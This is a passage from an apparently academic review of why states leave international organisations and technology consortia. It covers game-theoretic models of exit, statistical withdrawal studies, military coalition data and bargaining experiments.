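At a price of 1, the member never contributes, and the project has no budget. At a price of 25, it contributes every year until a severe crisis, then leaves. If each year carries a 5 percent chance of a severe crisis, the chance that it leaves within twenty years is about 64 percent. At a price of 15, it stays and still contributes in most years. The example holds K fixed, although frequent skipping would lower K by making future cooperation worth less. Rosendorff and Milner conclude that governments negotiating in advance would choose a moderate price for this reason.

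The price also means that the other members don't have to check whether a crisis is real. They only need to confirm that the government has paid, because a government with little to gain won't pay 15 to skip a contribution. *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure, and the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade* (Bagwell and Staiger, 2005) studies the same difficulty: each government's political pressure is known only to itself, and no outside authority enforces its commitments.

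Rosendorff and Milner think that shocks threaten democratic leaders more than other leaders. Their evidence is suggestive. The main users of escape clauses in trade are the United States, Canada, the European Union and Australia, but these are also large trading economies, and Rosendorff and Milner leave systematic tests to later work.

The model fits consortia badly in two ways. A tariff reduces the other country's exports, while a missed contribution has to be covered by the other members at once, so the price of missing one should probably go to them. The model also draws a new shock every period. This suits a temporary budget squeeze, but a government that has lost interest in the project may hold office for years. It would skip every payment it could and remain a member in name only.

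Domestic pressure may also depend on the rules. *Endogenous Politics and the Design of Trade Institutions* points out that most models take this pressure as given, and argues that they therefore miss important effects of escape clauses. In a consortium, others competing for the science budget might lobby harder once they knew that a minister could skip a year's contribution.

### Free exit as insurance

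An escape clause helps a government that is in trouble at home. The right to leave lawfully, usually after a period of notice, also protects a member against the other members. Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans argue in *Insuring the weak* that states which expect to be outvoted will ask for this right before they join.

In the model, a majority can pass whatever it likes by outvoting a weak bloc. A rich state can belong to the weak bloc if its views are unusual. Suppose this bloc gains 10 from the founding policies and would lose 4 by leaving without a legal right to do so. Once the organisation is running, the majority can change policy in its own favour at the weak bloc's expense.

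If the weak bloc has neither a veto nor an exit right, the majority can take 14 from it. The bloc is then 4 worse off than if it had never joined, and it would be just as badly off if it left. A state that foresees this will not join. If the bloc has a free exit right, the majority can take at most 10, and if it has a veto, the majority can take nothing. The majority would rather offer an exit right than a veto, and the weak bloc will accept either.

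In this version of the model nobody leaves, because the majority stops just short of driving the weak bloc out. An exit right may therefore protect members even if none has used it. But the weak bloc ends up with exactly zero, so any cost of using the exit right would make joining a mistake. Daßler and colleagues reply that norms and incomplete information stop real majorities from taking everything. That seems right, but then the majority's restraint does as much as the exit right to make membership worthwhile.

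In a sample of 264 organisations created between the mid-1940s and 2014, the founding treaty contains an exit clause in 41 percent of those that decide unanimously, 57 percent of those that decide by majority with equal votes, and 77 percent of those with weighted votes. Adjusted for subject area and differences in power among the founders, the estimates are about 40 percent with unanimity and almost 70 percent without it.

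This pattern is some evidence for the insurance explanation over the simpler idea that exit clauses respond to outside shocks. If each state feared a shock that would hit it alone, it would want an exit right whatever the voting rule. But founders choose voting rules and exit rules together, and the paper does not claim that one causes the other. Exit clauses were, if anything, rarer when founders' UN votes were more dispersed, although outliers should value them most.

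### Adding uncertainty to the core

Cooperative game theorists have also added shocks to their models, but they usually still treat each member as a single actor. They disagree about whether a division of the gains must be stable before the shock, after it, or in every case that might arise.

The expected-value core requires only that no group expects to do better by leaving. Suppose B's valuation is 50 with a probability of 90 percent and 5 otherwise, an average of 45.5. At the old cost shares, B expects to gain 12.2, and no group expects to do better outside. But if B's valuation turns out to be 5, it still pays 33.3 and loses 28.3. The test is convincing only if B does not mind risk and cannot leave after learning that its valuation is low.

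The robust core requires a division to be stable in every possible case. If B's valuation can be either 50 or 20, cost shares of 51 for A, 15 for B and 34 for C are stable in both cases. If the valuation can also fall to 5, no shares meet the requirement, because the core is empty when the valuation is 5. This is true even if the chance of that fall is one in a million.

Sakr, Araldo and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Investment under Revenue Uncertainty Based on Stochastic Coalitional Game Theory*, consider this too strict for investors, who expect to take some risk. They instead calculate a lower bound on the probability that no group would do better outside. Their example is a network operator and several service providers that jointly pay for computing equipment at the edge of a telephone network. When the providers are of similar size, the bound reaches 1. When revenues vary widely and good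 or bad periods persist, it can fall almost to zero, even though the investment is still very likely to profit everyone.

When the bound is near zero, the method cannot rule out a split between the partners, but this does not show that one will happen. Still, persistent shocks are the relevant ones for consortia, because a new government usually lasts for several budgets.

A sequential core lets the division depend on what happens and requires it to be stable after each shock. One version, the weak sequential core of the economists Habis and Herings, assumes that members cannot bind themselves in advance. For the facility, B could pay 33.3 when its valuation is 50 and 15 when it is 20. A and C would together pay 18.3 more in the second case, in effect insuring B. This works only if all three agree on which case has occurred. If B's valuation falls to 5, no division of the cost can keep B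 in.

| Test | When the division must be stable | Commitment | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected-value core | On average, before the shock | Members stay and pay whatever happens | Only the average matters |
| Robust core | In every possible case, at the same cost shares | No promise to stay, since nobody would want to leave | The worst case decides, however unlikely |
| Sakr and colleagues | With at least a known probability | Everyone commits money at the start | Members accept some chance of instability |
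| Sequential core | Again after each shock, at shares that can change | Members remain free to leave | Shares can move losses to members better able to bear them |

A consortium is closer to the last row than the first, because its members can usually leave after an election changes what they want. If an analyst averages over possible governments and finds the agreement stable, that finding applies to a treaty that members cannot leave.

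### Four countries and a cost of leaving

Members can also make leaving expensive. Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues (2026), in *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation*, calculate how expensive it has to be in an example with four countries. All four earn money from production that pollutes, but only countries 1, 2 and 3 suffer from the total pollution. Countries join or leave one at a time whenever this raises their own payoff, and a coalition is stable when no country wants to do either.

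If leaving has no cost, the only stable coalitions are pairs drawn from the first three countries. The paper's payoffs show why the full coalition is unstable.

| Country | Payoff in the full coalition | Payoff after leaving it | Gain from leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.412 | 13.333 | −0.079 |
| 2 | 7.912 | 7.833 | −0.079 |
| 3 | 3.412 | 3.333 | −0.079 |
| 4 | 3.076 | 4.500 | 1.424 |

At first, only country 4 wants to leave. Once it does, each of the others would gain 0.143 by leaving too, and one of them does. The four countries' combined payoff falls from 27.8 when all are members to 25.1 when only two remain.

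If leaving costs at least 1.424, country 4 stays and the full coalition is stable. The pairs also remain stable, so a cost of leaving does not by itself bring every country in. In the model, countries join in random order and reach the full coalition only if country 4 joins first, which has a probability of 19 percent. Grabisch and colleagues argue that farsighted countries would choose that route because it leaves all of them at least as well off. The order of joining matters less for a consortium that already has all its members.

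The figure of 1.424 also assumes that nobody compensates country 4 before it decides. The four payoffs from leaving add up to 29.0, which is 1.2 more than the full coalition produces, so compensation alone could not hold the coalition together. With compensation, a cost of leaving of about 0.3 per country would be enough. A consortium that can adjust its members' cost shares should therefore need a much lower cost of leaving than one that cannot.

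Exit costs conflict with the idea of free exit as insurance. Without compensation, an exit cost of 1.424 keeps country 4 in the agreement with a payoff of 3.1, although it would receive 4.5 if no agreement existed. Weak states that ask for an exit clause fear being in this position. The paper's own method of dividing the gains avoids the problem by giving country 4 exactly 4.5, so the exit cost is acceptable only with a promise about how members will share the gains.

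A penalty of 1.424 is also only just enough to keep country 4 in, so the country would leave if its gain from leaving rose slightly after an election. Higher penalties would prevent exit after larger shocks, but cautious governments would be less willing to sign.

### Threats that end in exit

In von Borzyskowski and Vabulas's bargaining theory, a member threatens to leave once its efforts inside the organisation have failed, including any attempt to use flexibility in the rules, such as an escape clause. The other members must then decide whether losing that member would be worse for them than changing the rules.

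Outliers often lose these arguments, and they are hard to satisfy because the small concessions that would be enough for a moderate member leave them almost as unhappy as before. They also get less from membership, which makes their threat to leave more believable.

The facility example shows how quickly a declining power can lose leverage. A pays 40, and B and C together gain 30. Without A they could only break even, so they would lose 30 if it left. If A expects to be able to pay only 25 in future, B and C would pay the other 75 and gain 15, so they would lose half as much if it left. A therefore has reason to make its demand now, and to ask for something hard to reverse, such as a change in the voting rules.

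This explains threats more easily than completed exits. If all members knew what membership was worth to each other, they would concede to genuine threats and ignore bluffs, and none would leave while terms existed that suited everyone. Daßler and colleagues note that strategic threats would achieve nothing in their model, because its players have complete information.

Suppose instead, as in the earlier example, that B claims its valuation has fallen from 50 to 20 and may be bluffing. To keep B in if the claim is true, A and C must cut its share from 33.3 to at most 20, which leaves them a combined gain of 20. If they refuse, their combined gain is 33.3 if B was bluffing and 10 if B was telling the truth and leaves. Refusing is better for them on average if the chance that B is telling the truth is below about 57 percent. If that chance is 50 percent, they refuse, and half the time they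 lose a member that better terms would have kept.

A may also fear that if it makes a concession to B, C will demand a similar one. And a minister in B who has promised voters a better deal may find it hard to keep B in the consortium without one, even if B would still benefit from membership.

Other governments and investors treat a state that leaves as less reliable, according to von Borzyskowski and Vabulas. Political risk firms are more likely to downgrade it, other states are less likely to sign treaties with it, and it is less likely to win a temporary seat on the UN Security Council. These consequences discourage casual threats to leave. They also make formal notice more informative than a complaint, because a state that gives notice has begun to put its reputation at risk. The notice period then gives both sides a last chance to settle.

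### Observations that would separate the models

The core with fixed payoffs gives a member no reason to leave if its benefits, costs and alternatives have not changed. The two-level model explains why a member would leave after an election even when all three, measured separately from the weight ministers give them, have stayed the same.

Differences in approval rules allow a sharper comparison. Two members with similar slack may suffer similar shocks, but one has to vote to leave while the other has to vote to keep paying. The core predicts the same outcome for both. On the two-level view, a divided government should remain in the consortium in the first case and stop paying in the second.

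Under the escape-clause model, members that can defer payments for a moderate penalty should fall into arrears during budget crises, then pay what they owe and resume normal membership. Where deferral is impossible or the penalty is very high, similar crises should lead more members to leave. If members leave equally often under both arrangements, temporary pressure is probably not why they leave.

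If exit rights work as insurance, majorities should treat minorities better in organisations that are easy to leave. The model predicts good treatment and no departures, so testing it would require a record of proposals that the majority softened or dropped, rather than a count of exits. Exit-cost models instead predict that departures cluster when leaving becomes easier, for instance at the end of a construction phase that members had promised to finance.

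The bargaining theory predicts more exits when the other members cannot easily judge what the project is worth to the member complaining, and fewer when that member's budget papers and industrial returns are public. The fixed-payoff core predicts no such difference because it does not account for what members know about each other.

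## Statistical studies of withdrawals

Statistical studies of withdrawal compare the few members that leave international organisations with the many that stay. Each observation is usually one state's membership of one organisation in one year, so an organisation with twenty members provides 200 observations over ten years. Researchers look for circumstances that are more common in the years when a member left.

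The first large study of this kind appeared in 2019. *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2024) summarizes it and names preference divergence and contagion (one exit prompting others) as the main drivers of withdrawal. It also links withdrawal to how democratic the country and the other members are, but reports no link with nationalism between 1975 and 2014.

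*International Authority, Democracies, and Exit from International Organizations* (Daßler and Heinkelmann-Wild, 2021) reanalysed the same data, which cover 493 organisations from 1945 to 2014. The reanalysis included 188 withdrawals in 162,127 observations, or one for about every 860 years of membership. At that rate, an organisation with twenty members would lose one about every 43 years. The data date each exit to the year the state announced it, which is useful for identifying triggers because the formal departure may come after another election.

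Since then, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas have extended their dataset to cover 1914 to 2022 and now count 387 withdrawals, or three to four a year. They found most of them by searching news archives, then drew on the organisations' own archives and other sources. Small organisations get little press coverage, so the dataset probably misses some withdrawals. Withdrawals did not become more frequent over the period, even though the number of organisations grew. The dataset ends before the American withdrawal announcements of 2025 and 2026.

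### Which members leave

Most of these studies use logistic regression. If p is the probability that a member leaves in a given year, the model is

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

where x₁, x₂ and so on describe the member and the organisation. Raising x₁ by one unit multiplies the odds of exit, p / (1 − p), by e to the power b₁. Ordinary logistic regression gives biased estimates when an event is this rare, so Daßler and Heinkelmann-Wild use a version that corrects for it. The table converts some of their main estimates into odds, with approximate ranges calculated from their standard errors.

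| Circumstance | Measure | Odds of exit multiplied by | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference divergence | One more point between a state's UN voting score and the members' average | 2.9 | 2.1 to 4.0 |
| Exit of the leading member | The largest economy in the organisation left the year before | 21 | 7 to 63 |
| Pooled authority | Majority votes bind every member | 2.2 | 1.3 to 3.6 |
| Change of government | A move between left, centre and right | 1.4 | 0.7 to 2.8 |
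| Nationalism | Any party in the country stresses national or ethnic identity | 1.4 | 0.7 to 2.7 |

One more point of distance in preferences would nearly triple the average risk of withdrawal, from about 1 in 860 a year to about 1 in 300. The risk would still be small, so an analyst who knew only a state's voting record would be right nearly every time by predicting that it would stay.

Change of government is the model's closest measure of a domestic shock. Daßler and Heinkelmann-Wild report no significant effect, but the range runs from a reduction of about a quarter to almost a threefold increase. A change of government could therefore matter nearly as much as one point of preference divergence without this test detecting it. The measure also misses budget squeezes and new ministers, so if Austria had left CERN in 2009, its exit would have been recorded as having no domestic cause.

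Choi (2022) finds that nationalism is an important driver of withdrawals, contrary to the 2019 study. Part of the disagreement may come from different definitions of nationalism. The measure in the table does not distinguish a country with a small nationalist party in opposition from one with a nationalist president, which would make any effect of nationalist governments hard to see.

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas argue that nationalism and populism have contributed to some exits but do not consistently drive them, since many nationalist governments stay in the organisations they inherit. This is a good reason not to treat nationalism as sufficient for exit. It doesn't rule out that nationalism raises the risk of exit, because whatever the motive for leaving, most states that have it stay.

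They are more confident that declining powers leave more often, as their bargaining theory predicts, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence on preference divergence. In the reanalysis, states that had lost military capability over the previous year appeared more likely to leave, but the estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from no effect. This result is also only weak evidence against the theory, because a single year's change is a poor measure of a decline that may take decades.

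### Being outvoted

Daßler and Heinkelmann-Wild studied whether states leave organisations that have power over them. They distinguished pooled authority, where a majority can bind members that voted against a decision, from delegated authority, where members hand tasks to an independent secretariat. They scored delegation from 0 to 6, giving half the points for an independent secretariat and the rest for powers to monitor members, settle disputes and enforce rules.

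Exit was more than twice as likely under pooled authority. For delegation, the paper reports an almost fourfold difference in the likelihood of exit between the lowest and highest scores, but its printed coefficient implies a factor of about 2.7. Pooling was associated with exit both before and after 1990, but delegation was associated with it only after the Cold War.

Both effects were stronger for democracies. Daßler and Heinkelmann-Wild attribute this to voters who punish governments for accepting unwelcome decisions. Authority made almost no difference when a state's preferences were close to those of its fellow members, presumably because a state that usually agrees with the majority can tolerate being outvoted.

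One example in this research is Britain's departure from UNESCO in 1985. The British delegation had tried several times to change how the agency raised its money and distributed its projects, but most other members refused. The minister responsible then called UNESCO poor value for money. Members of a technology consortium argue about much the same things, so voting rules could matter there too. But Britain was complaining about what it got for its contribution, so this case fits the payoff explanation about as well as the bargaining explanation.

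Other researchers have not reproduced the link between an organisation's authority and withdrawals. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas report no systematic relationship in their own tests, and their 2024 paper cites another study that also found none. Differences in how authority is measured may explain some of the disagreement. Daßler and Heinkelmann-Wild built their own indices because the established databases of authority cover too few organisations, and exits are too rare to study in a small sample.

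When researchers count exits by organisation rather than by member, exits are less common where the founding treaty has an amendment procedure and more common where it has a withdrawal clause. Both features seem to matter more than authority. The finding on amendment procedures suggests that renegotiation keeps members in, although founders who expected to get along may also have found it easier to agree on such a procedure.

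The same kind of analysis can roughly test whether members leave because they have outside options. Members do not leave more often when more organisations work in the same field and region, which is mild evidence against the payoff explanation. The evidence is only mild because a rival organisation is a useful outside option only if it offers the same thing and will admit the leaver, and a count of organisations measures neither.

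### Followers, threats and returns

In the table, the exit of the leading member multiplies the odds that another member will leave by about 21. This is compatible with what von Borzyskowski and Vabulas now say, that contagion across countries is unusual, because leading members seldom leave and most of the time nobody would follow. If the average risk of 1 in 860 rises twenty-one-fold, each remaining member has about a 2.4 percent chance of leaving in the next year. With nineteen members left, each deciding independently, the chance that at least one follows is about 37 percent.

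Clustering is clearer in data on treaties. Schmidt, in *Damaged Relations*, counts 572 cases between 1945 and 2010 of a state leaving a multilateral treaty while others remained bound by it. Of these, 222 were initial exits, so about three in five followed an earlier exit. This pattern could reflect contagion, but it could also mean that some treaties had become outdated or unfair and several members noticed at different times.

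The difference matters for the core, which allows for groups of members leaving together. None of the studies records whether the leavers cooperated afterwards, so they cannot show how often members left together because they could do better as a group.

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas estimate that states do not carry out about 90 percent of their threats to leave. The bargaining theory would predict this if the threats win concessions. But some politicians threaten to leave to please voters at home and may never have meant it. Separating these explanations would require counting the threats that states dropped after winning a concession, which the 90 percent figure does not measure.

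Formal notice of withdrawal appears to be much more serious than talk of leaving. In their 2024 paper, the pair count more than 400 announced withdrawals between 1913 and 2022. If the 387 withdrawals in their dataset are all completed exits, most states that gave notice did leave. In that case, the other members of a consortium should worry much more about a letter starting the notice period than about a minister's speech.

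About half of the states that leave an organisation later return to it. The eventual share may be higher, because recent leavers have had little time to come back. These returns suggest that many exits result from temporary conditions, such as a particular government or dispute. Returns may be rarer in consortia that build something. A state can rejoin a laboratory after ten years and use its machines, but a state that returns to an aircraft programme after the design phase has missed much of the work it might have wanted for its firms.

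Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas also studied how withdrawals affect an organisation's survival. Using data on 532 organisations from 1909 onwards, they found that withdrawals in general did not raise the risk that an organisation would die, but the exit of a founding member did. The exit of an economically powerful member was associated with survival, often because reforms followed or the member returned.

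These results are relevant to what game theorists assume the remaining members do after an exit. Under the gamma-core they stop cooperating, whereas under the delta-core they continue to cooperate with each other. Real organisations usually continue, so the delta assumption looks closer to the average case, and a member that wants to free-ride can often expect the others to keep cooperating.

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas's claim that exits are harmless on average calls for caution. These data count an organisation as alive unless it falls below three members, goes ten years without a plenary meeting or closes its secretariat, so one that had given up most of its work would still count. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas also treat the lack of a significant effect as support for their claim, although a small sample of deaths could produce the same result. The average may not apply to a half-built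 reactor that loses a third of its budget, which is in a different position from an organisation that mainly holds meetings.

### Members with a motive that stay

Weyrauch objects that preference divergence explains too little, because most states whose preferences are far from their fellow members' do not leave. As a rough illustration, suppose that a fifth of the 162,127 observations belong to states with a motive for leaving. Even if all 188 exits came from this group, these states would have stayed in 99.4 percent of their observations.

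States often stay despite divergent preferences, which is strong evidence against the claim that divergence is enough to cause an exit but weaker evidence against the claim that it raises the risk. Counting by year also exaggerates the problem, since a state that is unhappy for thirty years and leaves in the last one counts as 29 unexplained stays and one exit. The domestic explanation has the same difficulty, because democracies hold elections every few years and hardly ever withdraw from anything afterwards.

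An unhappy member might stay for several reasons. It may still benefit on balance, because the organisation provides something it needs even though losing votes is annoying. The losses from leaving may be too great. Or someone in its government may be able to block a withdrawal. Data on UN votes cannot distinguish between these reasons, because they show only that the state disagrees with its fellow members.

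Schmidt estimated one consequence of withdrawal by comparing how often treaty members and non-members ratified further agreements with a state before and after it left the treaty. In the seven years after an exit, the remaining members ratified 7.9 percent fewer agreements with the state that had left. Non-members showed no similar change, so the decline seems to come from the broken relationship rather than from a general reputation for unreliability. After exits from security and economic treaties, the decline also extended to agreements on other subjects.

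A 7.9 percent reduction would not deter a government that badly wanted to leave. But that figure is an average over very different treaties, and more prominent exits did more damage. Leaving a technology consortium could also do more damage than average, because the partners a member offends are often the ones it needs for its next project.

Weyrauch focuses on who can block an exit. For each government, he identified the ministers responsible for foreign relations, foreign economic relations and the economy, and used election manifestos to measure how far apart their parties were on international cooperation. Greater distance between these ministers' parties was associated with fewer motivated exits and more unmotivated ones.

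Weyrauch attributes the difference to public attention. He reasons that a dispute with the other members makes a proposed exit prominent, so the coalition partners have to argue it out. This is plausible, but he did not measure public attention.

Weyrauch's result also has limited application to consortia because he does not single out science and defence ministers, who usually run such projects. Austria's dispute over CERN, between the science minister and the chancellor, therefore fits the general idea that a divided cabinet can block an exit, but not the specific measure for which he found an effect.

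He also finds a very strong effect of other exits from the same organisation in the same year, which he reads as confirmation of contagion. But as he describes the variable, it counts all exits from the organisation that year, apparently including the one he is modelling, which would make some of the association automatic.

### Soldiers and alliances

Studies of military commitments are more relevant to joint projects in one respect, because a government that sends troops to a coalition has to keep paying for them, much as a consortium member has to keep paying for a reactor.

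*Political Leadership Changes and the Withdrawal from Military Coalition Operations, 1946–2001* (Pilster, Böhmelt and Tago 2015) examined 143 troop contributions by 62 states to 43 operations. It excluded the state leading each operation, because that state has stronger reasons to complete it. A withdrawal counted as early if a state withdrew its troops or changed their mission before the leading state did, and if historical records indicated a disagreement between the two. Nineteen contributions ended this way. In 33 cases, the contributing country's leader changed while its troops were deployed.

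A change of leader raised the risk of early withdrawal by about 10 percentage points on average, compared with an overall rate of 13 percent. Pilster and colleagues suggest this is because a new leader may have different beliefs about the use of force, may judge bad news more honestly than the person who sent the troops, and may owe less to the domestic groups and foreign allies that wanted them there. A new science minister could differ from a predecessor in the same ways.

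Countries that change leaders may differ from the rest in other ways, so Pilster and colleagues also paired each of the 33 cases with a similar contribution that had no change of leader. In this matched sample, the increase in risk was 11 to 28 percentage points, depending on the model. Matching can only remove differences the researchers measured, and the outcome apparently differed within only seven of the 33 pairs.

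One of those pairs is Australia and South Korea in the Vietnam War. Park Chung-hee ruled South Korea throughout and kept its troops in Vietnam until the United States ended operations in 1973. Australia had four prime ministers from the same party. The first two wanted to fight communism abroad, but the third, John Gorton, preferred forces based at home. He announced a gradual withdrawal in December 1969.

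The two countries also had different payoffs, which complicates the comparison. South Korea gained foreign earnings from the United States and a larger role in South Vietnam's economy, while Australia's economic benefits were much smaller. Pilster and colleagues reply that the Americans granted this aid because they expected South Korea to be the less reliable partner. If that is right, the payments may have kept a doubtful member in the coalition, as a renegotiated cost share is supposed to do.

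Pilster and colleagues' other results are consistent with payoffs also playing a role. States were about 24 percentage points more likely to withdraw early from neutral operations, such as peacekeeping missions, than from those that supported one side. They had expected this because neutral missions bring less tangible benefits. This evidence is indirect, but it suggests that both the value of the commitment and the identity of the leader affect whether a state stays.

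None of these estimates is very secure, because there were only 19 early withdrawals and the largest model has 14 explanatory terms. A new leader also appears to have a much smaller effect in democracies in the one model that lets the effects of leader changes and elections vary by regime type. The table gives the predicted risk of early withdrawal for an otherwise typical contribution.

| Contributing state | New leader | Same leader |
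|---|---|---|
| Democracy, with an election during the operation | 5.1% | 2.5% |
| Democracy, without an election | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| Non-democracy, with an election | 6.2% | 2.8% |
| Non-democracy, without an election | 13.1% | 5.9% |

A new leader roughly doubles the risk in every row, but for a typical democracy this adds 1 to 3 percentage points rather than 10. An election during the operation has a larger relative effect in democracies, roughly tripling the risk.

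Tago had earlier studied the democracies in the American-led coalition in Iraq between 2003 and 2006. According to Pilster and colleagues' summary of his 2009 article, governments were more likely to end their commitments in months when they held elections, but a change of leader by itself made no clear difference. This evidence is limited because it comes from a single war that was unpopular in many of these countries, and because coalition members were watching one another.

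Studies of alliances suggest a different conclusion. *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments* (Leeds, Mattes and Vogel 2009) examines bilateral alliances between 1919 and 2001 and records when a new leader drew support from different groups in society than the previous leader had. These changes were associated with ending alliances before their scheduled dates in non-democracies but had no effect in democracies.

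### Why the military studies disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from studying different events. When Gorton replaced Holt as Australia's leader, he had the same party behind him. Pilster and colleagues count this as a change, whereas Leeds and colleagues would look for a shift in the groups supporting the government. Pilster and colleagues could not properly test the effect of such a shift in democracies, because only two of their democratic cases, Italy in Lebanon in 1983 and Ireland in Cyprus in 1973, combined it with an early withdrawal.

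The commitments also place different demands on governments. In peacetime, a new government may have to do little to maintain an alliance beyond leaving the treaty alone. A troop contribution costs money every month and may lead to deaths, so a new leader soon has to decide whether to continue it. A consortium under construction is closer to a troop contribution because governments must decide in each budget whether to keep funding it, although it does not put troops at risk.

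Elections can matter even when the leader does not change. Australia's Labor government insisted on an early withdrawal from Somalia well before the election of March 1993, which denied the opposition a line of attack. A study that tests only for changes of leader would find no political cause for this withdrawal. The Spanish government that took office after the March 2004 election brought 1,300 soldiers home from Iraq within two months, as its leader had promised during the campaign. That case involved both election timing and a change of leader, and their effects are hard to separate in a single case.

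Democratic institutions probably explain part of the remaining difference. Leeds and Mattes argue in *Domestic Interests, Democracy, and Foreign Policy Change* (2022) that the way democracies choose leaders and make policy limits both the incentive and the opportunity to change course. In alliances, UN voting and economic sanctions, they found that non-democracies were more likely to change policy when a leader with different supporters took over, but democracies were not. In trade, both were more likely to do so.

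Technology consortia may resemble trade more than alliances. They benefit identifiable groups, such as the firms and regions that get the contracts, and a new government may represent different ones. If so, the stability of democracies in alliances would be a poor guide to how long they stay in an aircraft programme. Nobody has tested this directly, and the comparison with trade might not hold for basic research, where the benefits are less concentrated.

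Together, the military studies suggest that domestic politics can trigger an exit from a costly shared commitment. They give much weaker support to the idea that any change of leader is enough to cause one. The timing of elections and whose support a new government depends on are better warning signs than turnover alone.

### From organisations to consortia

Findings on withdrawal from formal organisations apply only partly to technology consortia. Exits should be rare there too, threats to leave should greatly outnumber them, and the remaining members will often continue. These patterns hold across many kinds of organisation. The estimated size of any single effect is much less likely to carry over, because it depends on what the organisations do and how the study measured each circumstance.

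Preference divergence is the best-supported cause of exit, but UN votes are weak evidence of what a state wants from a joint project. Two states can vote the same way at the UN and still disagree about which of them will build an aircraft's engine. A measure for consortia would have to compare what members want from the project, such as the performance, delivery date and work for their own industry.

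None of these studies measures a characteristic function, which would require estimating what each member, and each group that could plausibly leave together, would achieve outside the organisation. The studies instead compare single members and use indirect signs of dissatisfaction. They therefore can't show whether an organisation had a non-empty core when a member left, or whether better cost shares would have kept that member in.

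Statistical studies of withdrawals are limited in how well they can compare the effects of payoffs and domestic politics. Payoffs are poorly measured, so a weak result for them might be due to the measure even if payoffs matter. Changes of leader are easier to date and record, which gives the domestic explanation an advantage in these tests. Even so, it has not done clearly better than the payoff explanation in the data on formal organisations.

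None of the datasets described here identifies science or arms projects separately. The data on formal organisations classify them as political, economic or security bodies, with no category for research, and exclude programmes without a permanent secretariat. It is unclear whether anyone has compiled a separate dataset of exits from science or arms projects.

A dataset on technology consortia would have a severe rare-events problem. Twenty consortia with ten members each, followed for 40 years, would provide 8,000 years of membership. At one exit per 860 years of membership, the dataset would contain about nine exits. A very strong effect could show up in nine cases, but they would be too few to separate the influence of elections, budgets, cost shares and rival projects.

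Researchers could make better use of so few cases by starting with the exits. For each member that left, they could pick two or three that stayed in the same project that year, then use earlier budget papers and contract records to estimate how much slack each had. Comparing members of the same project would make differences in slack or domestic politics easier to see. Recording threats, arrears and reversed announcements separately would also show whether the members that stayed had been offered better terms.

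## Laboratory and survey experiments

Researchers can't observe in statistical data what each group of members could secure by itself, but in a laboratory they can set those values and tell every participant what they are. If people who know the exact payoffs don't divide gains as the core predicts, there is less reason to expect governments to do so when they have to estimate the payoffs. Researchers can also test the domestic explanation with survey experiments, by varying one detail in a description of a withdrawal and asking voters what they think of the politician responsible.

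### Three students and a known gain

In *The Core and the Equal Division Core*, Shinoda and Funaki (2025) had 360 students at Waseda University in Tokyo bargain in groups of three. In each of ten games, all three students together could secure 120 points, pairs could secure between 30 and 120, and a student left alone got nothing. Player A had the most valuable pairings and player C had the least valuable. For up to five minutes, anyone could propose a group and a division of its points. The round ended when everyone in a proposed group had accepted.

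The experiment produced 1,200 outcomes, half of them in games with an empty core. All three students joined in 14 percent of trios when the core was empty and in 48 percent when it was not. Of the 285 three-way agreements in games with a core, 185 (65 percent) lay inside it. When the trios that split up are included, only 31 percent of the 600 trios in these games agreed on a core division. More than half of those core agreements came from a single game, in which the pairs were worth so little that 40 points each was a core division.

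The existence of a core also seems to matter less than these averages suggest. In three of the games, A and B could secure 100 points together, and A and C could secure 90. These games differed only in the value of B and C as a pair, and the students mostly ignored that pair. All three students joined in 22 percent of trios in the game with an empty core and in 26 percent in each of the other two.

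In a fourth game, A and B could secure 90 together, A and C 70, and B and C 50. A could expect 45 from an even split with B, so C had to offer A more than 45 and keep less than 25. B then got nothing. B and C could have taken 25 each without A, but they overlooked this option because they were bidding against each other for A. Two junior partners in a consortium might likewise compete for its largest member and overlook a partnership with each other. An analyst who lists every possible group may therefore overstate the threat from groups that nobody is considering.

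Four of the five games with an empty core are also weak tests, because A and B could secure the full 120 without C. Shinoda and Funaki acknowledge that this alone may have discouraged three-way agreements. Leng avoids the problem in *An Experimental Implementation of the Core*, where all three players together could secure 150 points, which was always more than any pair could. More than 600 students at Nanjing Audit University played 30 rounds.

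| Core | Value of A and B | Value of A and C | Value of B and C | Trios in which all three joined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 140 | 100 | 90 | 14% |
| Empty | 140 | 120 | 70 | 7% |
| A single division | 130 | 90 | 80 | 43% |
| A single division | 130 | 110 | 60 | 25% |
| Larger | 130 | 80 | 60 | 76% |
| Larger | 130 | 100 | 40 | 41% |
| Largest, includes the equal split | 90 | 50 | 40 | 90% |
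| Largest, includes the equal split | 90 | 70 | 20 | 90% |

In the four middle games, A and B could always secure 130 points together, so C added 20. All three players still joined much more often when the core was larger. A and C could also secure less together in the games with a larger core, which may be why the size of the core mattered in these four games but hardly at all in the three similar games in Tokyo.

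Games with an empty core ended fastest, after about 19 seconds in the later rounds, although bargaining in them could in principle go on forever. Two players reached an agreement that excluded the third. If governments behave similarly, a project without a stable division of the gains is more likely to start with few members than to lose one member after another.

### The pull of equal division

Leng's table has two games with a "larger" core. Their cores are the same size, but all three players joined in 76 percent of trios in the first game and 41 percent in the second. In the first, A and B can take 65 each and leave C 20, and no pair could get more on its own. In the second, A and C would reject that division because together they could get 100 instead of 85. Every core division in that game gives A at least 80 and B at most 50. Players apparently found it harder to agree when the stable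 divisions were very unequal.

He, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Decentralized Matching with Transfers*, studied experimental markets where participants paired off and divided what each pair produced. Who matched with whom, and how much they produced in total, depended partly on whether an equal split was in the core, although standard cooperative theory predicts no such effect.

In Tokyo, 148 of the 367 three-way agreements gave each student exactly 40 points, although that division was in the core in only one of the ten games. Many of the other agreements outside the core were in the equal division core, a weaker standard that the economist Reinhard Selten proposed in 1972. A division meets this standard unless some group could leave, split its own total evenly and make all its members better off. In the game whose core was the single division of 70, 30 and 20, only one of the 31 three-way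 agreements matched it, but another 19 met Selten's standard. Students seem to have compared each offer with a few simple alternatives rather than with every division a pair could arrange.

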